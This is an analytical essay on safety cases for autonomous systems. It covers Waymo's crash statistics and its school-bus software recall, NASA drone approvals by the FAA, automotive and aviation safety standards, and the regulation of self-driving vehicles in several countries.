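The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The first figure is based on 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75 percent. Results varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

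IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies, which must report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. This comparison can show that a fleet has unusually few intersection crashes for its total number of crashes, but not whether that total is low.

### What the comparison depends on

Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense parts of cities, where people crash more often. The benchmark therefore covers passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by its share of Waymo's mileage. The weighting can change the result substantially. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a driverless fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the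 right benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with 2.4 crashes per million miles then has 50 percent fewer crashes than the benchmark, though only 14 percent fewer than the human average.

The benchmark also explains much of the difference between cities. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

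Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while companies running driverless cars must report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this by raising the count of human drivers' injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32 percent of them are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. IIHS instead removed driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, which left 22 percent of 736. Deciding which crashes to remove took judgement, but the two approaches lead to similar figures for injuries.

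The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with newer human-driven cars. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the newer cars, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. Some Waymos drive empty, with no occupants to injure, but this also explains little, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same.

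A harder problem is that Waymo keeps changing the software while it collects the data. Its totals combine all versions, because separate totals would be too small for firm conclusions. The average is therefore weak evidence about any one version. In autumn 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so a version in use for nine weeks would cover about 18 million miles. If that version had doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have caused about 12 more, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 81 percent.

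Deaths are too rare to assess. Suppose human drivers in these cities had one fatal crash per 100 million miles. They would have had 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven, and a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 7 percent chance of having none, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If driverless cars had fatal crashes at half the human rate, it would probably take around 2.6 billion miles to show it. Waymo therefore doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. Instead, it cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they don't test for other kinds of crash that driverless cars may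 cause.

### Cars that drove past school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. As with Cruise's car, a manoeuvre that is sensible in some situations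 was hazardous in this one.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. That day, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a media report of that incident led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. The news also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found 20 illegal passes from the first week of classes in August onward. The district's bus drivers had not reported any. If some of those passes came before mid-September, the new software is unlikely to have caused them.

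Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Carrier Management (2025) reports that on 20 November the Austin school district wrote that five illegal school bus passes had occurred that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. The cars involved may not have had the repair yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked in an email whether it would (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

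That month the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports two or three more illegal passes after the test.

One pass in January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

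In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

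Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is not public. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 20 in the roughly 36 school weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had halved. Citations are also a poor measure, because they depend on cameras and enforcement, and because schools close for the summer.

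### Which claims failed, and when anyone could have known

Any safety case for these cars must claim that a car stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the signals are off. The autumn passes contradict that claim. The January pass contradicts another necessary claim, that remote staff answer the car's queries correctly. An audit of how the remote assistance programme works might not reveal how often its staff misread a bus. The later incidents also count against the claim that the recall had removed the problem, although some may have causes that the recall did not address.

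Waymo monitored its cars for such events. It found the September case itself, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of passes. But Waymo took 38 days after the first known case to decide to repair the software, and another 18 days passed before every car had the repair.

A safety indicator with a suitable threshold might have shortened that. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), spoke of thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there were 3,000 a week and the safety case allowed one illegal pass in 10,000, a rule to investigate after three illegal passes in a week would cause a false alarm in fewer than one week in 250. If a new version raised the rate to one in 1,000, the rule would have about an 82 percent chance of detecting the change within two weeks, which would have been around the end of September.

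The rule works only if someone counts the passes. In the autumn cases the car had usually recognised the bus, so its log could show that it stopped and then left while the arm was still out. When the car or a remote worker misreads the signals, the log may record a normal drive past a parked bus. Bus cameras are then the better source, because they don't rely on the car's perception.

In principle, engineers could have had an earlier warning by replaying recorded school bus encounters with the August software and counting how often it classified the car as blocking a bus the car had stopped for. The count should be close to zero, and getting it doesn't require any car to pass a real bus. Waymo didn't state in its filing whether it ran such a test.

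The filing gives the faulty behaviour, its cause, the repair and the dates of the main decisions, which is more than the public learns about most software. But it doesn't explain how the safety argument changed. It doesn't identify the claim that failed, the threshold for action or why tests before release missed the problem. It also omits what two internal committees found when they considered how the risk compared with that of human drivers. NHTSA asked for much of this information in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and what measures and criteria Waymo used to judge safety.

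### Good averages and acceptable risk

Philip Koopman wants developers to use indicators to find out whether their claims are false. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, build on Koopman's work with Wagner and contrast indicators with evidence, which engineers gather mostly before an assessment to support a claim. A new fleet should meet every threshold from the start, but with so little data nobody can be very confident that it does. The decision to deploy therefore also depends on sound engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to act on the indicators. If a threshold is breached, developers should make a repair and perhaps ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause. Wagner and Carlan also warn developers not to accept low quality at launch and rely on updates to fix the bugs.

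Koopman does not accept a good average safety record as an answer to a breach. In a 2024 talk, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Koopman argued that millions of miles of driving come nowhere near proving safety, and that safety involves much more than net statistical risk. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* applies this argument to Waymo, which had cited its overall record after its vehicles repeatedly passed school buses. Koopman objects that the company chose to keep exposing children to a danger it could have avoided.

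A good average doesn't refute that complaint, because the average can stay good while one group bears a new and preventable risk. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, while human drivers would have done so in about 93. If the school bus fault had led to five more such crashes, all involving children, the total would have been 12, still 87 percent below the human figure.

Waymo responds that its cars do better than people here too. A spokesperson told The Independent that the cars have one-twelfth as many crashes with pedestrian injuries as human drivers, that the company aims to outperform people around school buses, and that its performance had improved materially since the update. Waymo also cites RAND Corporation research, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. This argument has some merit, because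 if Waymo had stopped its service at school times, some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, and five human drivers drove past the same bus in January.

But a police official for the Austin schools told The Texas Tribune (2026) that drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Thousands of cars with the same software can repeat a mistake until the company corrects it. Waymo says on its website that crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses the safety case to decide this. By that standard, a low rate of pedestrian injuries could not justify continuing to drive near school buses after the claim about stopping had failed. Waymo needed a specific argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, and it has not published one in any detail.

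Waymo also had the option of restricting when and where its cars drove, which it used for other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent repair for cars that were liable to drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving when its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction during the hours when children were travelling to and from school.

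## Regulatory approvals, standards and law

Waymo didn't need a federal regulator to approve its safety case before its cars drove without a human driver, but American drone operators who want an exception to the flight rules have to convince the FAA beforehand.

The strength of such an approval as evidence depends on how often the authority rejects unsound cases. Suppose it approves 95 percent of sound cases. If it approves 60 percent of unsound ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a case is sound by only about 1.6. If it approves 10 percent of unsound ones, an approval multiplies those odds by 9.5. The best-documented NASA cases all succeeded, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how often the authority approves unsound cases.

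### Radar in place of observers

In an experiment that ended in late 2013, NASA flew drones from Oliktok Point in northern Alaska to take measurements at the edge of the Arctic sea ice. FAA policy required people on the ground or in a chase aircraft to watch for other traffic. The weather and the location made that impractical, so NASA proposed using an air-defence radar instead, and the FAA required a safety case for the substitution. Denney, Pai and colleagues describe how they built the safety case in *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*.

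The drones flew to and from international airspace through a corridor 17 nautical miles long, one mile wide and 2,000 feet high. The team had to show that the radar would detect an approaching aircraft early enough for a drone to get out of its way:

1. A drone at the midpoint is 8 nautical miles from either end. At 70 knots, its top speed against a 10-knot headwind, it needs 411 seconds to leave, plus 30 seconds if it has to turn around.
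2. In those 441 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 knots covers 30.65 nautical miles.
3. With a margin of one mile, the radar must detect aircraft at least 31.65 nautical miles away.

The manufacturer specified a range of 40.5 nautical miles, but flight tests with a light aircraft showed only 33. The shorter range was still enough, but it left much less time to decide. An aircraft heading for the southern end of the corridor would take 127 seconds to fly from 40.5 to 31.65 nautical miles away, but only 19 seconds from 33. The team therefore changed the procedure so that a drone could enter the corridor only after the crew had monitored the airspace for a set time, found it clear and judged that it would probably stay clear.

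Because the team recorded its reasoning, a later engineer can also see when that reasoning no longer holds. For example, a 20-knot headwind would reduce the drone's speed to 60 knots and increase the required range to 36.4 nautical miles, more than the radar achieved.

The team identified five classes of hazard, all with a high initial risk:

| Hazard | Main measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
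| The radar fails | An outbound drone turns back; an inbound one continues while air traffic control tracks it | High / medium |
| The radar display fails | A second display; the same flight procedures | Medium |
| The control links fail | Backup links; the drone circles at a preset point | Medium |
| A fast aircraft arrives from the north, where radar coverage is incomplete | The drone dashes for the nearest end or changes course and altitude | Medium |
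| An aircraft is in the radar's blind cone overhead | Observers check the sky before takeoff | Medium |

The team's risk matrix classed a high risk as unacceptable. The first entry in the table is "High / Medium", and the table doesn't show when the risk stayed high. One of the two worst cases the team identified was a radar failure while a drone was inbound, in which case the drone would keep flying. If the submitted case had the same entry, either the FAA accepted a risk that the applicants' scale ruled out, or it had a further reason that the paper doesn't give.

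The northern gap was also serious because an aircraft approaching from due north at 250 knots could reach the corridor less than four minutes after the radar detected it, while a drone might need more than seven minutes to leave. The team considered this highly unlikely because the pilot would have needed permission to enter US airspace, and air traffic control would have warned about the drones.

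Other parts of the case depended on assumptions too. Cargo aircraft capable of 250 knots or more flew between nearby airports, but the team assumed from their past routes that they would stay away. The team had little data on local traffic, so it estimated likelihood qualitatively. It left out human error on the grounds that NASA's crew training dealt with it, which resembles Boeing's confidence in its pilots.

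The operating restrictions compensated for some of this uncertainty. Only one drone could use the corridor at a time, and only in weather clear enough for other pilots to see it. The crew had to confirm that the radar was working, and NASA told local airports and operators about the flights. The team planned to record actual traffic during the experiment and update the safety case if its assumptions proved wrong.

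The FAA approved the case, which the team believed was the first successful one for civil drones using ground-based radar in US airspace. The approval is not evidence for graphical arguments, because the team submitted a report in the FAA's preferred format. The team thought this format collects evidence but often leaves the reasoning implicit. Denney and Pai sketched a GSN version as an alternative, with one branch for hazards and another for compliance with regulations.

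The flights themselves could not have shown that the risk was low either. The three scheduled flights a day meant six trips through the corridor each day. A month without a collision would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than one trip in 60 ends in a collision.

### Several drones at once

NASA's next project was a traffic management system for many small drones. Denney and colleagues obtained FAA approval to fly several of the drones beyond their pilots' sight over sparsely populated land, in airspace shared with other aircraft. Clothier and colleagues explain that this was difficult because the test range, in California's Central Valley, was near several small airports, and low-flying agricultural aircraft were known to cross it. The drones could fly as high as 700 feet.

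This safety case included structured arguments for the systems that detected and avoided other aircraft. It also used bow tie diagrams to show how radar, avoidance manoeuvres, an independent means of aborting a flight and emergency procedures worked together. The regulators wanted to see this overall picture and the size of the risk reduction, and they asked for details of particular barriers such as the radar. Their questions suggest that the risk model persuaded them at least as much as the argument diagrams did.

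Denney lists two sites for this stage of the project, Crows Landing in California and Reno-Stead in Nevada. *Flight Test Evaluation of an Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) Concept* (Johnson, Jung and colleagues, 2017) reports on the Reno-Stead flights of October 2016. Eleven kinds of drone made 74 flights in five days, totalling 13.5 hours and reaching up to 1.5 miles from their pilots. The flights showed that the traffic system was workable. Because visual observers still helped whenever a drone was out of its operator's sight, the flights did not show that the two radars covering the area could replace them.

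NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia later set out to fly drones without them. Its safety case, published in full as *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023), covers up to five drones at once, three of them beyond sight. The drones would stay below 400 feet near an air force base, while crewed aircraft stayed above 900 feet. The drones could fly only when the base's control tower was open. They carried software that could steer them away from other traffic, but only as a backup in case the crew failed to act.

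The case lists eleven hazards. The barriers reduce the probability of a collision with a crewed aircraft by one category but leave its severity in the worst category. For an unrecoverable failure of a drone or its control station, the overall risk rating improves from 2 to 3, although the severity and probability do not change. Either an entry is wrong or the barriers made no difference to that hazard. A reader can find this inconsistency in minutes because the document gives both ratings and their components.

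Langley planned two internal reviews before every phase of testing to check the assumptions, verify the barriers and update the analysis. NASA has since flown several drones there without a visual observer, after special approval from the FAA and its own reviewers.

### From exceptions to general permission

Other operators have received similar approvals. According to the FAA, in January 2023 the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma obtained its first waiver to fly without observers, using ground radar and signals broadcast by other aircraft. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that UPS's drone subsidiary received permission that September to replace observers along its routes with ground-based surveillance. Around Dallas, the FAA has authorized companies to share their planned routes and keep their drones apart, provided the drones stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft.

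The FAA can now also evaluate a surveillance service once and let many operators rely on the result. Unmanned Airspace's *NUAIR receives first FAA surveillance-as-a-service UTM authorisation* describes the first such approval, for a network in central New York. Each operator no longer has to prove that the radar works, but would still have to show that it suits its own flights, since the Alaskan calculation depended on the drone's speed as much as on the radar's range.

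In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, to replace much of this case-by-case process. By then the agency had spent more than ten years learning from individual safety cases what such rules should contain.

The drones in these approvals rely on radar, procedures and trained crews to stay away from other aircraft, so the approvals give little indication of how the FAA would judge a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway.

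### Standards for road vehicles

Four standards cover different parts of the problem for cars. The taxiing aircraft shows how they differ, although none of them applies to it.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electrical and electronic parts, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as an intact camera that can't detect road markings against a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI, including whether the training images suit the task. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the entire autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people around it.

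| Standard | Edition | Is an argument required? | Who assesses it? | What happens in service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018; third in preparation | Yes, a safety case | An assessor who may work for the manufacturer but needs more independence as the risk rises | The manufacturer monitors vehicles and analyses the impact of changes |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022; revision under way | It provides a general framework for one | The manufacturer arranges the review | The manufacturer watches for newly discovered risks |
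| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Yes, a safety case | An assessor independent of the developers | Safety indicators test the claims, and the developer updates the case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Yes, an assurance argument for the AI | The manufacturer arranges the review | The manufacturer keeps checking the AI's performance |

Two of the four are changing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* dates the ballot on the draft of that part of ISO 26262 to 14 October 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would not appear before 2027 and would have to address artificial intelligence. ISO says that, under the draft of Part 7, the new edition will not apply to systems already in production or development when it comes out. Cars designed under the 2018 edition could therefore stay on the road for many years after it is replaced.

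The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists it as a working draft as of July 2026. The draft keeps the 2022 edition's aim, the "absence of unreasonable risk" from a system's insufficient specification or performance. Waymo uses almost the same words for the top-level goal of its safety case. Neither the standard nor Waymo's public outline of its safety case defines "unreasonable" numerically.

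ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* describes the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers topics from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for an assurance argument. ISO can issue a publicly available specification like this one faster than a full standard, and must later revise, convert or withdraw it. This suits a field whose methods go out of date quickly, but manufacturers may have to rework arguments they based on the specification.

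A manufacturer can also satisfy a standard and still overlook a more important decision. Graydon and Holloway give the example of electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep a skidding car on the road. ISO 26262 covers the design of the system if the manufacturer fits one, but not the decision whether to fit one, which may affect safety more.

### Aviation's unfinished guidance

For conventional aircraft software, applicants follow DO-178C, and the FAA or its European counterpart, EASA, decides whether to accept the result. DO-178C sets objectives for showing that software meets its requirements, and relies on a separate analysis of the aircraft to make those requirements safe. It doesn't require a safety case. The DO-178C method starts from complete written requirements, which the network on the taxiing aircraft doesn't have.

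In *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Morris and Brat (2025) find it unclear whether any path to certification exists for aircraft systems that use AI. They propose careful changes to aviation's existing standards for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety, along with new tools and early work with the authorities. This approach would keep methods that certifiers know, but it would also keep any reliance on complete requirements that the changes overlooked.

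EASA has gone furthest toward detailed guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and sets objectives for data, training, explanation and continuing safety assessment. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA assesses whether applicants have met its objectives, so they don't need a single structured argument, but they still have to justify their data and methods.

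The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan of work and sets no requirements for applicants. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, because an authority can test a fixed network but would need another way to control one that keeps changing. The taxiing aircraft's network stops learning before it enters service.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's technical standards, have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when Morris and Brat gave their presentation in April 2025. The FAA-sponsored runway alignment study instead built an explicit argument around three general properties. Aviation therefore has at least two possible models, a prescribed process and an explicit argument.

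### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Under the Act, the government authorizes a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act leaves it to later regulations to detail what evidence a company must submit. In June 2025 the government said it would permit small commercial passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

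The Act also provides for investigations and monitoring after authorization, and makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold relevant safety information or give false information. The offence would cover conduct like that of Cruise, whose first written reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The European Union adopted technical rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. A national authority must approve each type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it, and the 2022 rules limited approvals to small series. The manufacturer has to analyse the hazards, explain how the design controls them, and show that it has a working safety management system. The authority audits this material, has the vehicle tested and receives reports on its performance in service. Much of this would belong in a safety case, though manufacturers do not have to present it as one connected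 argument. The EU's AI Act leaves road vehicles and civil aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. That is why Waymo faced questions about its safety reasoning after its cars had passed school buses. Two federal proposals would change this. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case and safety management. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety case.

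A duty to have a safety case could achieve very little by itself, since the Nimrod aircraft had one and still crashed. The law would also have to specify who reads the case, what expertise they need, and whether they can stop the vehicle from operating. In the voluntary programme, companies that expected a bad assessment could stay out.

### Fixed rules or arguments

The case for prescriptive rules is strongest where engineers already know the danger. A company can't argue its way out of a rule, and an inspector can check compliance without following a long chain of reasoning. A rule requiring automatic fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot duct would have protected the Nimrod's crew, however carelessly anyone filled in the hazard log. Rules also treat competitors equally, while a safety argument may succeed because it is well written or its assessor is lenient.

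Arguments are most useful where the rules don't fit. The rule on observers had a good purpose, but applying it literally would have ruled out the Arctic flights. A safety case let NASA achieve the same purpose by other means and showed the FAA the limits of those means. Clothier and colleagues describe a drone operation to inspect gas wells and pipelines across a large area of Queensland. Ground radar was probably impractical there, so a rule based on the Alaskan solution would have been wrong for Australia.

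Rules can also become obsolete as technology changes. Graydon and Holloway point out that a ban on most backward jumps in a program might once have prevented errors in low-level code, but would make no sense for most modern programming languages. A rule about the number of layers in a neural network could become just as obsolete.

In practice the two approaches overlap. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the applicant argues for them and the certifier agrees. A prescriptive standard also contains an unstated argument that software developed by following it will be good enough.

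Graydon and Holloway warn that little is known about whether that argument holds. Aviation's good safety record doesn't show that it does, because careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe systems. At a workshop Graydon and Holloway organized, several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard.

The workshop produced four meanings of what it is for a standard to "work", and each would need a different test. A standard might limit the uncertainty about a safety claim, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the power to demand improvements. Prescriptive rules seem best suited to preventing known mistakes, while safety arguments seem better at exposing uncertainty in a new design. Either could help a capable certifier demand improvements, but would do little if the certifier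 only checked that the documents existed.

For the taxiing aircraft, a mixture of rules and argument makes the most sense. The authority could prescribe tests for the brakes, separate power supplies for the barriers, and a minimum number of runs in each kind of weather. It could then require an argument for whatever the rules don't yet cover, such as why the training pictures represent the runway and why the network and its monitor won't fail together. Authorities could also publish anonymized accounts of the cases they refused or sent back, and explain why. Applicants would learn what fails to persuade, and outsiders could begin to judge how far to trust an approval.
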